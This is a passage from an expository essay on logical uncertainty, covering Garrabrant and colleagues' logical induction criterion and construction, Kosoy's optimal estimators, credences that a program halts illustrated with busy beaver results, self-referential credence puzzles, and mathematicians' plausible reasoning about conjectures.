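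Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Until the deductive process lists "A or B", there are open worlds in which both are false and the trader has lost its $5. Afterward, at least one is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. It makes this profit even though PA will never prove which of its shares pay out.

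Now take the trader's net worth, cash and shares together, on every day and in every world that is open on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum, but its possible gains eventually pass any sum one can name. The definition of a good reasoner follows directly:

*A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process.*

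A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor. The bookie who had run the flaw search to step one trillion bought a ticket on halting for 20 cents and collected $1. His 80-cent gain does not violate the criterion, because it is finite, and neither would a thousand such gains. The criterion excludes only mistakes that an efficient program could keep turning into profit forever. An agent can therefore satisfy it without the omniscience that the original Dutch book argument demanded, but not if it keeps ignoring a pattern that such a program could exploit.

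### A market in digits

Suppose each day's new sentence says that a certain digit of pi, far beyond any the traders can compute, is a 7. The price is always 0.30, but only one in ten of these digits is a 7, and no efficient rule can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common. A trader that sells one share on each of ten days receives $3.00. On average, one of the ten digits is a 7, so the trader pays out $1.00 and keeps $2.00, or 20 cents a share.

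This trader does not exploit the market if it sells a share every day, even though it seems certain to get rich. The deductive process takes a very long time to settle such remote digits, so after a thousand sales the trader may have $300 in cash and a thousand unsettled shares. In some open world all thousand digits are 7s, so the trader owes $1,000 and is $700 in debt. Each further sale adds 70 cents to that possible debt, so the trader's net worth has no lower bound.

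The remedy is to cap the number of unsettled shares. The trader sells one share and waits until the deductive process settles that digit before selling another, so it never has more than 70 cents at stake on unsettled digits. A run of 7s could still put it in debt for a while, but the debt is bounded because the long-run frequency of 7s is one in ten. Its gains average 20 cents a share and grow without limit, so this trader does exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 0.30.

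The same strategy works against any price that stays above 0.10 by a fixed margin. At 0.11 the trader makes only a cent a share on average, but it can trade forever. If the price is too low, a trader can buy instead. Ten shares at 4 cents each cost $0.40 and pay $1.00 on average. A price that is usually right but returns to 0.11 infinitely often still gives a trader infinitely many chances to sell. So for any margin, however small, the price must eventually stay within that margin of 0.10.

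The full proof needs two refinements. The trader's order must be continuous in the price, so it grows smoothly as the price moves away from 0.10 instead of jumping from nothing to a whole share. The trader must also check whether the deductive process has settled the earlier digits, which may take more steps than it has. On day n it therefore runs the check for at most n steps and treats a digit as unsettled if the check has not finished. It may detect a result long after the deductive process has listed it, but it always does so eventually.

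The general theorem covers any sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, provided PA can prove or refute each one. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences approaches p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even if the rule uses the market's own prices. For every such pseudorandom sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

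### Which digits cost ten cents

Garrabrant and colleagues say in their paper's summary that a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for large n, if late digits are hard to predict. But the criterion doesn't allow the agent to keep betting at 10% on the 1,000th digit on day 1,000, the 1,001st on day 1,001, and so on.

The confusion comes from the word "efficient", which here means that a trader's running time is polynomial in n itself, not in the number of digits in n. On day 87,653, a trader allowed n² steps has more than seven billion of them, which is enough to compute the 87,653rd digit of pi by known methods. If the price of "the nth digit is a 7" stayed at 0.10, a trader could compute each digit, buy the share when the digit was a 7 and sell it when it was not. It would gain 90 cents on each share it bought and 10 cents on each it sold, again keeping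 only one unsettled share. So as n grows, the price on day n has to approach 1 when the nth digit is a 7 and 0 when it is not.

For the 10% result, the position of the digit has to grow much faster than n. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which in its usual form gives positions 3, 7 and 61 for the first three days and a number far too long to write out for the fourth. A trader can easily write down the sentence "the digit at this position is a 7", but there is no known way for it to compute the digit in the time available.

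With current methods, traders would already be unable to compute the 10^n-th digit in the time they have. But traders can also read the market's prices, and a logical inductor may run for much longer than any of its traders. If it had computed a digit, the price could reveal it, and the sequence would no longer look random to a trader. The Ackermann positions are so remote that the inductor could not realistically compute those digits in time either. The result still assumes that 7s make up a tenth of these digits of pi and that no efficient rule can predict where they fall, which nobody has proved.

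The 10% price for each digit is also temporary. Each of these sentences is provable or refutable in PA, so its price eventually goes to 1 or 0. The theorem describes the odds the agent gives before that happens.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. The basic step is to find prices at which a single known trader cannot gain. Suppose the trader will buy 10 × (0.40 − price) shares of some sentence. At a price of 0.20 it buys two shares, and at 0.70 it sells three. Setting the price at 0.40 prevents it from gaining because it makes no trade at that price.

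When a trader deals in many sentences, its order for each may depend on all the prices, so one cannot fix the prices one at a time. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous rule that moves the points of a solid cube to points of the same cube leaves at least one point in place. Here a point is a list of prices, one for each sentence that the trader deals in. The rule is as follows:

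1. Work out how many shares of each sentence the trader would buy at these prices, counting sales as negative purchases.
2. Add that number to the sentence's price.
3. If the result is above 1, replace it with 1. If it is below 0, replace it with 0.

If the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each sentence the trader either makes no trade, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it can't make money in any world. The exact prices may not be fractions, so a subroutine called MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. This limits the trader's total gain to at most $1.

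An inductor has to withstand all efficient traders at once, so the construction combines them into one. A program can list every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and run each listed program only up to its limit. A listed program that has not returned a valid strategy by then makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list. A subroutine called Budgeter then gives a trader a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader's losses beyond b in some open world, and stops the trader if the budget is already gone. It has no effect on a trader that never risks as much as b dollars.

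A third subroutine, TradingFirm, adds up the traders' orders, including one more trader each day. It counts each trader many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b). These weights shrink fast enough that the traders' combined losses can never exceed $2.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its losses are limited, so a large enough budget would never restrict its trades. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of this trader's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on all the other traders, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices in response to the firm's combined order so that the firm's total gain stays below $1. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

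### What follows from the criterion

The construction is designed only to produce prices that are computable and that no efficient trader can exploit. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists ten further properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. All ten follow from computability and resistance to exploitation. The usual proof describes a trader that would exploit any market without the property in question.

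For example, the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

The limits are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the deductive process to list the theorem and then buy a share every day, for a sure gain of 5 cents each time. Similar traders enforce the addition rule. But Abram Demski had already described a procedure with coherent limits in 2012, and, as the previous section showed, coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the credences on any particular day. The advance in logical induction is that the agent recognizes patterns long before the proofs arrive.

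Provability induction is the central result of this kind. If an efficient program writes out a theorem each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always return 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this as a general rule. For each input n, PA can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2, because the record of the run is a proof, but the run may take billions of years. If the price of this claim kept dropping below 0.95, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying a share and waiting for the run to finish. The agent must therefore learn to trust each new claim on the day it appears.

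Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the work of two mathematicians. Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down formulas without rigorous proofs, and G. H. Hardy tried to prove them. After verifying enough of the formulas, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

Even if the agent has no idea which of the three numbers the slow program will return, its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must come to add up to 1. The same holds for any linear relation between sentences that an efficient program can write out, such as one sentence implying another or exactly three out of seven being true. A logical inductor must learn to respect such a relation even in cases that will not be proved until much later, whereas under Hacking's rule the relation constrains the agent's credences only once the agent has noticed it.

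The agent also avoids becoming certain without proof. A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if PA does not refute it, and below 1 if PA does not prove it. To see why, suppose the price of a sentence that PA cannot refute fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but the number of its shares would grow without limit, and there would always be an open world in which each share was worth $1.

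A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are true. For a logical inductor, if the share of true claims among those assigned a probability near 0.8 converges over time, it converges to about 0.8. But the share may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block repeats one claim, that a particular remote digit of pi is even. The right probability for each sentence is 0.5, because nobody can predict the digit. But the tenth block contains a billion sentences, about nine times as many as all the earlier blocks together. If that block's digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and an agent that assigned each one a probability of 0.5 looks badly calibrated.

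The poor record in this example comes from making a billion bets on one fact. If an efficient program can determine whether each claim in a series is true before the agent has to price the next one, the average gap between the agent's prices and the truth does go to zero. Later sections cover other theorems, which apply the criterion to claims about whether programs halt and about the agent's own present and future credences.

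### What the criterion leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desirable properties and report that their algorithm has the first twelve. It lacks the next three. One is that the agent's credence in a true generalization should approach 1 as it checks more instances, but Sawin and Demski showed that this is incompatible with other properties on the list. The other two are being efficient enough to use and being able to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision. It is unclear whether the algorithm has the last two properties, which are giving sensible answers about logically impossible suppositions and letting old evidence support a new theory.

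Many of the twelve hold only in the long run, so twelve out of seventeen is less impressive than it sounds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with arbitrary numbers. They give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day. If the deadline for the risky plan is the 23rd day, the criterion therefore allows a credence of 0.01, 0.99 or 0 that the flaw search would halt.

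A particular algorithm produces definite prices on day 23, but those prices depend heavily on the order in which it lists its traders, and the order is arbitrary. Traders near the top of the list have much larger weights and dominate the early prices, while a trader with a better method may not enter the market for a million days. The theorems hold for every order, so they give no reason to prefer one set of early prices to another. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee to an agent with one plan and one deadline. It is more relevant to an agent that faces an endless series of similar decisions, because it rules out making the same detectable mistake forever.

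No program can compute, in general, how long one must wait before the prices are reliable. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. Then one could decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day, after the one computed for that margin, on which the price is below 1 by at least that margin. Finding such a day would show that the sentence is not a theorem. One of the searches must succeed, since the price of a non-theorem converges to a limit below 1. But no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it, so no program can compute the waiting times.

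The algorithm is also extremely slow. To find each day's prices, MarketMaker tries possible price lists one after another, and for each list it checks the firm's profit under every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. A hundred sentences have more than 10^30 such assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no program can carry out but which resembles many useful methods of combining predictions.

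Even a fast version would not solve the problem that Savage raised in 1967, because the algorithm does not account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Someone who cares only about the flaw search cannot direct it to that question and related facts. It simulates traders in the order of its list, regardless of what they trade in. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could decide what to compute and consult a partly trained inductor about which facts are likely to be relevant, but they call this purely speculative.

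The algorithm does not depend on using polynomial-time traders. Admitting only traders that run in, say, linear time would reduce the computation required, but the algorithm would miss patterns that take more work to detect. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed choosing a narrow domain, using only very fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices by gradient descent, a standard method of improving a solution in small steps. They left open the empirical question of whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns. Ten years later, Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026) recommended logical induction to mathematicians as one way for a program to assign a credence to another program's behavior while still looking for a proof. The survey describes the original version, with polynomial-time traders.

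### Estimators for a family of questions

Another approach from the same period, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), starts with an imagined bet. You are walking with a friend when a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate. Your friend, who is only guessing, offers 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. Near a number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the chance here is about 6%. You can check in your head that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Ruling out these divisors multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, raising it to between 22% and 24%, depending on rounding. At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%. The number turns out to be 271 × 28,099, so you lose the bet, but accepting it was reasonable.

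To make this precise, Kosoy considers a whole family of yes-or-no questions, together with a probability distribution over the questions of each size. An estimator is a program that takes a question and returns a number. Its error is the average of (estimate − answer)², where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If 24% of the numbers that pass the same checks as the one on the plate are prime, then always answering 0.24 gives an average error of about 0.18, compared with 0.24 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

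error of P ≤ error of Q + ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the questions get larger.

Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions, they are well calibrated, the estimates for mutually exclusive answers can be added together, and conditional probabilities work as expected. In some cases from cryptography, the best estimate is 1/2. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are yes-or-no questions about their inputs that no efficient program can answer noticeably better than by guessing at random.

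As with the digits of pi, the estimate depends on what counts as "efficient". Programs can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would make hardly any error on large plate numbers. The estimate of 24% suits a person who has only mental arithmetic and a few seconds.

Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist for every such family, under a suitable definition of negligible error, if the estimator may receive a short string of advice for each size of question. This is not much help in practice, because the advice is the best short program for the job, and the theorem gives no way to find it. A more useful result covers families for which a program can efficiently generate random questions along with good estimates of their answers. For example, a program can easily multiply two large primes and then ask for a digit of the smaller one, although the question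 is hard to answer from the product alone. Here the estimator can generate many solved examples, try all programs up to a certain length on them, and use the one with the smallest error. This too would be very slow, but the estimator learns from examples of the kind of question the agent has to answer.

The two theories differ most in the claims they cover. Logical induction gives odds on every sentence of the language, including those that PA can never settle. Kosoy doubts that such odds always mean something. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled within a known time. But nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on whether an odd number can equal the sum of its smaller divisors, and a bet on the continuum hypothesis might never be settled. Logical induction avoids the need to settle bets by valuing shares in every open world. This constrains how the prices of related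 sentences fit together, but if PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, no theorem will show that a price of 0.2 was better than 0.6.

By Kosoy's standard, "the flaw search halts within 10^100 steps" is a better claim to bet on than "the flaw search halts", because it has a definite time limit, even if an impractical one. But an estimator also needs a distribution of similar questions, and the agent has only one flaw search. The agent's odds will depend on whether it treats the search as a typical short program, a typical search for flaws in plans, or a typical search that has already failed a million times.

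## What odds should an agent give that its own subroutine halts?

Running a program can prove that it halts, but cannot by itself prove that it never will. If the flaw search stops at step 1,000,001, the agent knows that the plan has a flaw. If the search is still running after a trillion steps, the agent has ruled out only that it halts within those steps. The agent should still lower its credence that the search will halt, because a search that was going to halt might well have done so by then. How much to lower it depends on how long the agent expected a successful search to take.

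### A million silent steps

Suppose that before the search starts, the agent's credence that it will ever halt is 0.30, and that half of this credence is on the first million steps. When those steps pass without a result, the agent sets the weight of early halting to zero and scales up the rest, as in Pettigrew's rule:

| Possibility | Before | After a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Halts within the first million steps | 0.15 | 0 |
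| Halts later | 0.15 | 0.15/0.85, about 0.18 |
| Never halts | 0.70 | 0.70/0.85, about 0.82 |

In general, if the initial credence in halting is h, and a fraction F of it is on the steps already run, the new credence is

h(1 − F) / (1 − hF).

The agent has to supply F, and the resulting credence depends heavily on its value. The same million steps reduce the credence from 0.30 to about 0.004 if F = 0.99, but only to 0.28 if F = 0.1.

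Two agents who agree on F after a million steps can still disagree later. Suppose one thinks the chance that a flaw is still to come halves with every further million steps, and the other thinks it halves with every tenfold increase in steps. Both have a credence of 0.18 after one million steps. After ten million, the first agent's credence is 0.0004 and the second's is still about 0.10, though neither ever reaches zero.

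### A general rule about waiting

Instead of guessing, the agent might use a theorem about all programs. Calude and Stay give one in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, under two assumptions. The first is that the program is an N-bit string, chosen uniformly at random and run on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program). The second is that a running time is drawn independently from a computable probability distribution over the positive integers. For any k, one can then compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^−k of ever halting (less than one in a million for k = 20).

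The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption. The proof adds up the probability that the distribution gives to times after T, and this sum shrinks as T grows, whatever the programs do. With one distribution that Calude and Stay construct, waiting k steps plus a constant is enough for a program of any length.

That cannot be true of the actual share of programs that halt late. Suppose one could compute, for every N and k, a time after which fewer than one in 2^k of all N-bit programs would still halt. There are only 2^N such programs, so with k = N, fewer than one, and so none, would halt after that time. One could then decide whether any program halts by running it until that time, but no algorithm can decide this for every program. The theorem's small probability therefore comes from the assumed distribution of running times, much as the agent's 0.18 came from its assumed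 F.

Another result in the paper depends less on an assumed distribution. If an N-bit program halts at time t, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and print t. So t has a short description, which most large numbers lack. After 2^(2N + a constant) steps, the times at which the program could still halt become a vanishing fraction of all times. This doesn't make halting unlikely, because a program needs only one time at which to halt. The threshold is also too high to be practical. A million is about 2^20, so a million steps would reach it only for programs shorter than ten bits, while Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program for testing Goldbach's conjecture.

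The threshold depends on the choice of machine. One can build a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" tests the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the threshold tiny without making the hypothesis any easier to test.

None of this transfers well to a program that somebody designed. Most random strings do nothing in particular, but a programmer wrote the flaw search to work through an endless list, so it will probably still be running after a million steps unless it finds a flaw early in the list. People also tend to write such searches when they can't foresee the result, so it is unusually hard to predict whether these programs halt.

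### Every machine with five states

The busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, provides an exact count for very small programs. It uses Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that move along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, reading and writing one cell at a time. A table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. The machine halts when it reaches a blank entry in the table. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when started on a tape of 0s.

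The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for that many steps before halting in 1989, and its table has ten entries. The next year, Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that no halting machine of the same size runs longer. An online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic position, proved this in spring 2024 in the proof-checking language Coq.

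S(5) is 47,176,870, so a five-state machine that is still running after that many steps will never halt. The agent can't count on having such a bound for the flaw search, because no program can compute S(n) for every n.

The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and its results show what the odds of halting would be for a machine picked at random from the list:

| Steps without halting | Machines still running | Number of these that will halt | Share that will halt |
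|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 181,385,789 | 48,379,894 | 27% |
| 130 | 133,018,354 | 12,459 | 1 in 10,700 |
| 4,100 | 133,006,078 | 183 | 1 in 727,000 |
| 47,176,870 | 133,005,895 | 0 | 0 |

The starting share is close to the agent's initial credence of 0.30. But if the agent treated the flaw search as a typical machine from this list, its credence after a million silent steps would be below one in 700,000, not 0.18.

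The shares also depend on which machines are counted. The list leaves out machines that differ from listed ones only in the names of their states or in entries they never reach. Including them would bring the total to 16.7 trillion and could change the shares considerably. There is also little reason to think that the flaw search resembles the machines on the list. Most of those that halt do so by reaching a blank entry within 130 steps, whereas the flaw search halts only if it finds a flaw.

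### Proving that a program never halts

Filling in the last row of the table required proofs, because waiting can't show that a machine runs forever. Blanchard and colleagues describe programs called deciders, each of which can prove this for many different machines. Most deciders look for a certain kind of set of configurations. A configuration is the machine's state, its position and the contents of the tape. The set must include the starting configuration and no halting one, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to a configuration in the set. A machine that starts in such a set never leaves it, so it never halts.

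The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, runs for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a pattern that repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps. An observer watching only its first trillion steps would see no sign of the loop. The proof for Skelet #17, the last of the thirteen to be solved, took almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

Six states allow far longer runs. One six-state machine halts, but only after more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. As of 2025, no one knew whether another, Antihydra, halts. In effect, Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. A counter starts at 0, rises by 2 at every even number and falls by 1 at every odd number. The machine halts if the counter ever drops below 0.

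Suppose the numbers are even or odd as unpredictably as coin tosses, and let x be the chance that the counter ever falls one level below where it is now. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall three levels. This gives

x = 1/2 + x³/2,

and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. From a count of c, the machine has to fall c + 1 levels to halt, so the chance is x^(c + 1). With the counter already above a billion, the estimate that Blanchard and colleagues report is about 5 × 10^−224,394,395.

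For a different six-state machine, they report a 2/5 chance of halting. Both machines have six states and neither is known to halt, so counting similar machines would give them the same odds, but analyzing what each one does gives enormously different odds. Such estimates can still be badly wrong. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a poor model can assign probability 1 to a machine halting even when there is a proof that it never does.

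The agent has the flaw search's code, so it can do a similar analysis. Suppose that beyond the first million candidates, the nth has a 1/n² chance of being a real flaw. The chance that any of the remaining candidates is a real flaw is then at most about one in a million. If the nth has a 1/n chance instead, and the candidates are independent, the search is practically certain to halt eventually. The agent can't distinguish these two cases from a million failed checks alone.

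### What a logical inductor learns about halting

Nobody has to choose a reference class for a logical inductor, because traders can exploit any efficiently detectable pattern that its prices miss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about halting. In each, an efficient program writes out one program and its input per day.

1. **Halting patterns.** If every program in the series halts, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth program halts approaches 1.
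2. **Provable non-halting patterns.** If PA can prove, for each program in the series, that it never halts, the credence on day n that the nth program halts approaches 0.
3. **Not anticipating halting.** If no program in the series ever halts, whether or not PA can prove this, then for any computable function f, the credence on day n that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0.

All three follow from provability induction. PA can prove every claim in the first series and refute every claim in the second. It can also refute every claim in the third, because each has a time limit, f(n).

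Only writing out the programs has to be quick, and f may grow as fast as the Ackermann function. An agent that expected every program to halt would satisfy the first theorem, so that theorem would be trivial on its own. To satisfy both theorems, the agent must tell the two kinds of series apart.

The third theorem covers programs for which PA can't prove whether they halt. One example is a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, but PA can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The inductor's credence that the program will halt therefore stays above zero, even in the limit. But the inductor learns not to expect a contradiction within 10^n steps, or any other computable number of steps.

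The series may also repeat the same program every day, so the theorems apply to a single flaw search that the agent thinks about for longer and longer. If the search never halts, the agent eventually stops expecting it to report a flaw within any computable time. That helps the agent decide whether to wait for a report, but it is less helpful for judging the plan, because a flaw can do damage even if the search would take 10^100 steps to find it. If the search runs forever and PA can't prove that it does, none of the three theorems determines where the agent's credence that a flaw exists will settle.

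### A program that consults the agent

In all these cases, the agent's credence has no effect on whether the program halts. Now suppose that a designer wants the flaw search to treat overconfidence as a flaw. On day n, the agent receives a version of the search that does only the following:

1. It computes the agent's credence on day n that this very program will halt.
2. If the credence is below p, it halts.
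3. Otherwise, it runs forever.

If the agent's credences are computable, there is a program that halts exactly when the agent's credence that it halts is below 0.2, because standard methods allow a program to refer to its own code. This program halts if the agent is nearly certain that it runs forever, and runs forever if the agent is nearly certain that it halts. An intermediate credence doesn't help an agent that knows its own credence exactly. If the agent knows that its credence is 0.19, it can work out that the program halts and should be certain of that. If it knows that its credence is 0.2 or 0.21, it should be certain that the program runs forever.

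Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, studies the same problem with a threshold of 0.5 and calls it the Probabilistic Liar, after the sentence "This sentence is not true." Bowen contrasts it with a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Her chance changes smoothly with her credence, so the two must be equal at some point, which is 0.5. The program's behavior jumps from halting to running forever at p, so no credence matches the result.

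As Bowen reports, Michael Caie showed in 2013 that this makes two attractive principles conflict. One is that credences should be coherent, and the other is that a rational agent should know its own credences. An agent that satisfied both would have to give the program's halting a credence of 1 whenever its actual credence was below p, and 0 otherwise.

Bowen proposes that the agent suspend judgment by holding a set of credences instead of a single number. This relaxes coherence in a principled way, but the puzzle returns with a new sentence about the contents of the set. Bowen replies that the agent's attitude to that sentence should be indeterminate, and likewise for each further sentence of this kind. This approach is less useful to an agent that has to post odds. The program also needs an instruction for handling a set instead of a number, and a designer could choose that instruction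 to recreate the problem.

### Why the credence converges to p

A logical inductor assigns a single probability to each claim. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a series of such self-referring claims, the probability it assigns on day n converges to p. Suppose that p = 0.2 and the price of "today's program halts" is 0.10 on infinitely many days. The program halts on each of those days, so a trader can buy a share for 10 cents and later collect $1. If the price is 0.30 on infinitely many days, the program runs forever on each of them, and PA can prove this from the computed price. A trader can sell a share for 30 cents and never pay anything out. Either trader would exploit the market, and the same argument works for any fixed distance from 0.2, however small.

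The price may be above or below 0.2, but it is so close that no efficient trader, whose orders must be continuous in the price, can profit by predicting which side it is on. If the share of days on which the program halts converges, its limit is 0.2, so the odds are reasonable even by the standard of calibration.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". As you become more confident that the claim is true, you have more reason to doubt it, and as you become more confident that it is false, you have more reason to believe it. This pushes your credence so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

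The uncertainty is temporary. After day n, the agent can compute its day-n credence precisely enough to tell which side of 0.2 it was on. Its later credence that the day-n program halts then goes to 1 or 0. This doesn't affect the program, which uses only the credence from day n.

### Knowing one's own credences approximately

The inductor escapes Caie's conflict partly because it has only inexact knowledge of its present credences. The introspection theorem describes that knowledge. It uses an efficiently generated series of sentences, one per day, an interval such as 0.1 to 0.3, and a margin for each day. The margins can be arbitrarily small, provided they shrink toward zero and an efficient program can compute them.

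Suppose the agent's credence in the nth sentence on day n is between 0.1 and 0.3, and more than the margin away from either endpoint. Then on the same day the agent is nearly certain that this credence is in that interval. If the credence is outside the interval by more than the margin, the agent is nearly certain that it is outside. The remaining doubt shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem does not cover credences within the margin of an endpoint.

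This exception is necessary because if the agent could always tell whether its credence was below 0.2, it would know whether the consulting program halts, and its credence could not stay near 0.2. The theorem also covers only what the agent believes today about today's credences, so it gives no reason to trust tomorrow's.

For most purposes, an agent needs only approximate knowledge of its own credences. Suppose it faces a long series of risky plans and carries out a plan only if its credence in a flaw is below 0.2. If that credence is 0.18, the agent will eventually be able to predict confidently that it will go ahead, once the margin of error in its estimate of the credence is below 0.02. If the credence is 0.1999, the agent may not be able to predict its decision until it has finished computing the credence.

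## How do mathematicians judge unproved claims?

Mathematicians have long made estimates like the one for Antihydra. Before spending years on a conjecture or building other work on it, they need some idea of how likely it is to be true. Officially, only a proof counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote that mathematics by its nature prefers proof to confirmation by examples, wherever a proof is possible. Yet number theorists hold strong opinions about many open conjectures.

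### The case for Goldbach's conjecture

Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, reports that mathematicians are close to certain that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Part of their evidence is that computers have checked every such number up to about 4 × 10^18, any of which could have refuted the claim, and found no counterexample.

Mathematicians have also proved weaker versions of Goldbach's conjecture. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number from 7 up is the sum of three primes, which would follow from the conjecture (subtract 3 and write the remaining even number as the sum of two primes). Others have proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors, and that the share of even numbers up to N that are exceptions to the conjecture approaches zero as N grows.

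The checks also show that the conjecture holds by a wide margin. Even numbers near 100,000 can be written as the sum of two primes in at least 500 different ways, and the number of ways tends to rise as the numbers grow. For a large even number to be a counterexample, the number of ways would have to drop suddenly to zero.

Mathematicians also consider each other's opinions, which Paseau calls higher-order evidence. A number theorist who finds the case for an unproved claim convincing should become less sure on learning that equally well-informed colleagues are not convinced.

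### Pólya's patterns

George Pólya collected arguments of this kind in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) and reduced them to a few patterns. The three patterns in this table follow from the rules of probability. A is a conjecture with a credence of 0.3, and B is a related claim that mathematicians have just settled.

| What they learn | New credence in A | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B, and B is true | P(A) / P(B) | If P(B) was 0.5, A rises to 0.60 |
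| A and B exclude each other, and B is false | P(A) / (1 − P(B)) | If P(B) was 0.4, A rises to 0.50 |
| B implies A, and B is false | (P(A) − P(B)) / (1 − P(B)) | If P(B) was 0.1, A falls to 0.22 |

If a conjecture A implies a consequence B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in A after confirming B is therefore the prior credence in A divided by the prior credence in B, so a less expected consequence raises it more. For example, if the prior credence in A is 0.30, confirming B raises it to 0.60 when the prior credence in B is 0.5, but only to 0.32 when it is 0.95.

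The same formula shows why varied evidence supports A more than repetitive evidence does. After several consequences of A have been verified, verifying another multiplies the credence in A by 1/p, where p is the credence in the new consequence given the earlier ones. If the new consequence closely resembles the earlier ones, p is already near 1 and the credence in A hardly rises.

Arguments from analogy need a further assumption. Pólya's explanation was that two analogous claims may share a common ground. Suppose a mathematician thinks it 50% likely that claims A and B share one. If they do, each is 90% likely to be true, and if they don't, each is 30% likely, in both cases independently of the other claim. Her credence in A is then 0.6. A proof of B raises her credence in the common ground from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises her credence in A to 0.75.

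The Riemann hypothesis had support of this kind. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of it for function fields, which are built from polynomials and share many properties with ordinary numbers. The connection turned out to be real. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for function fields.

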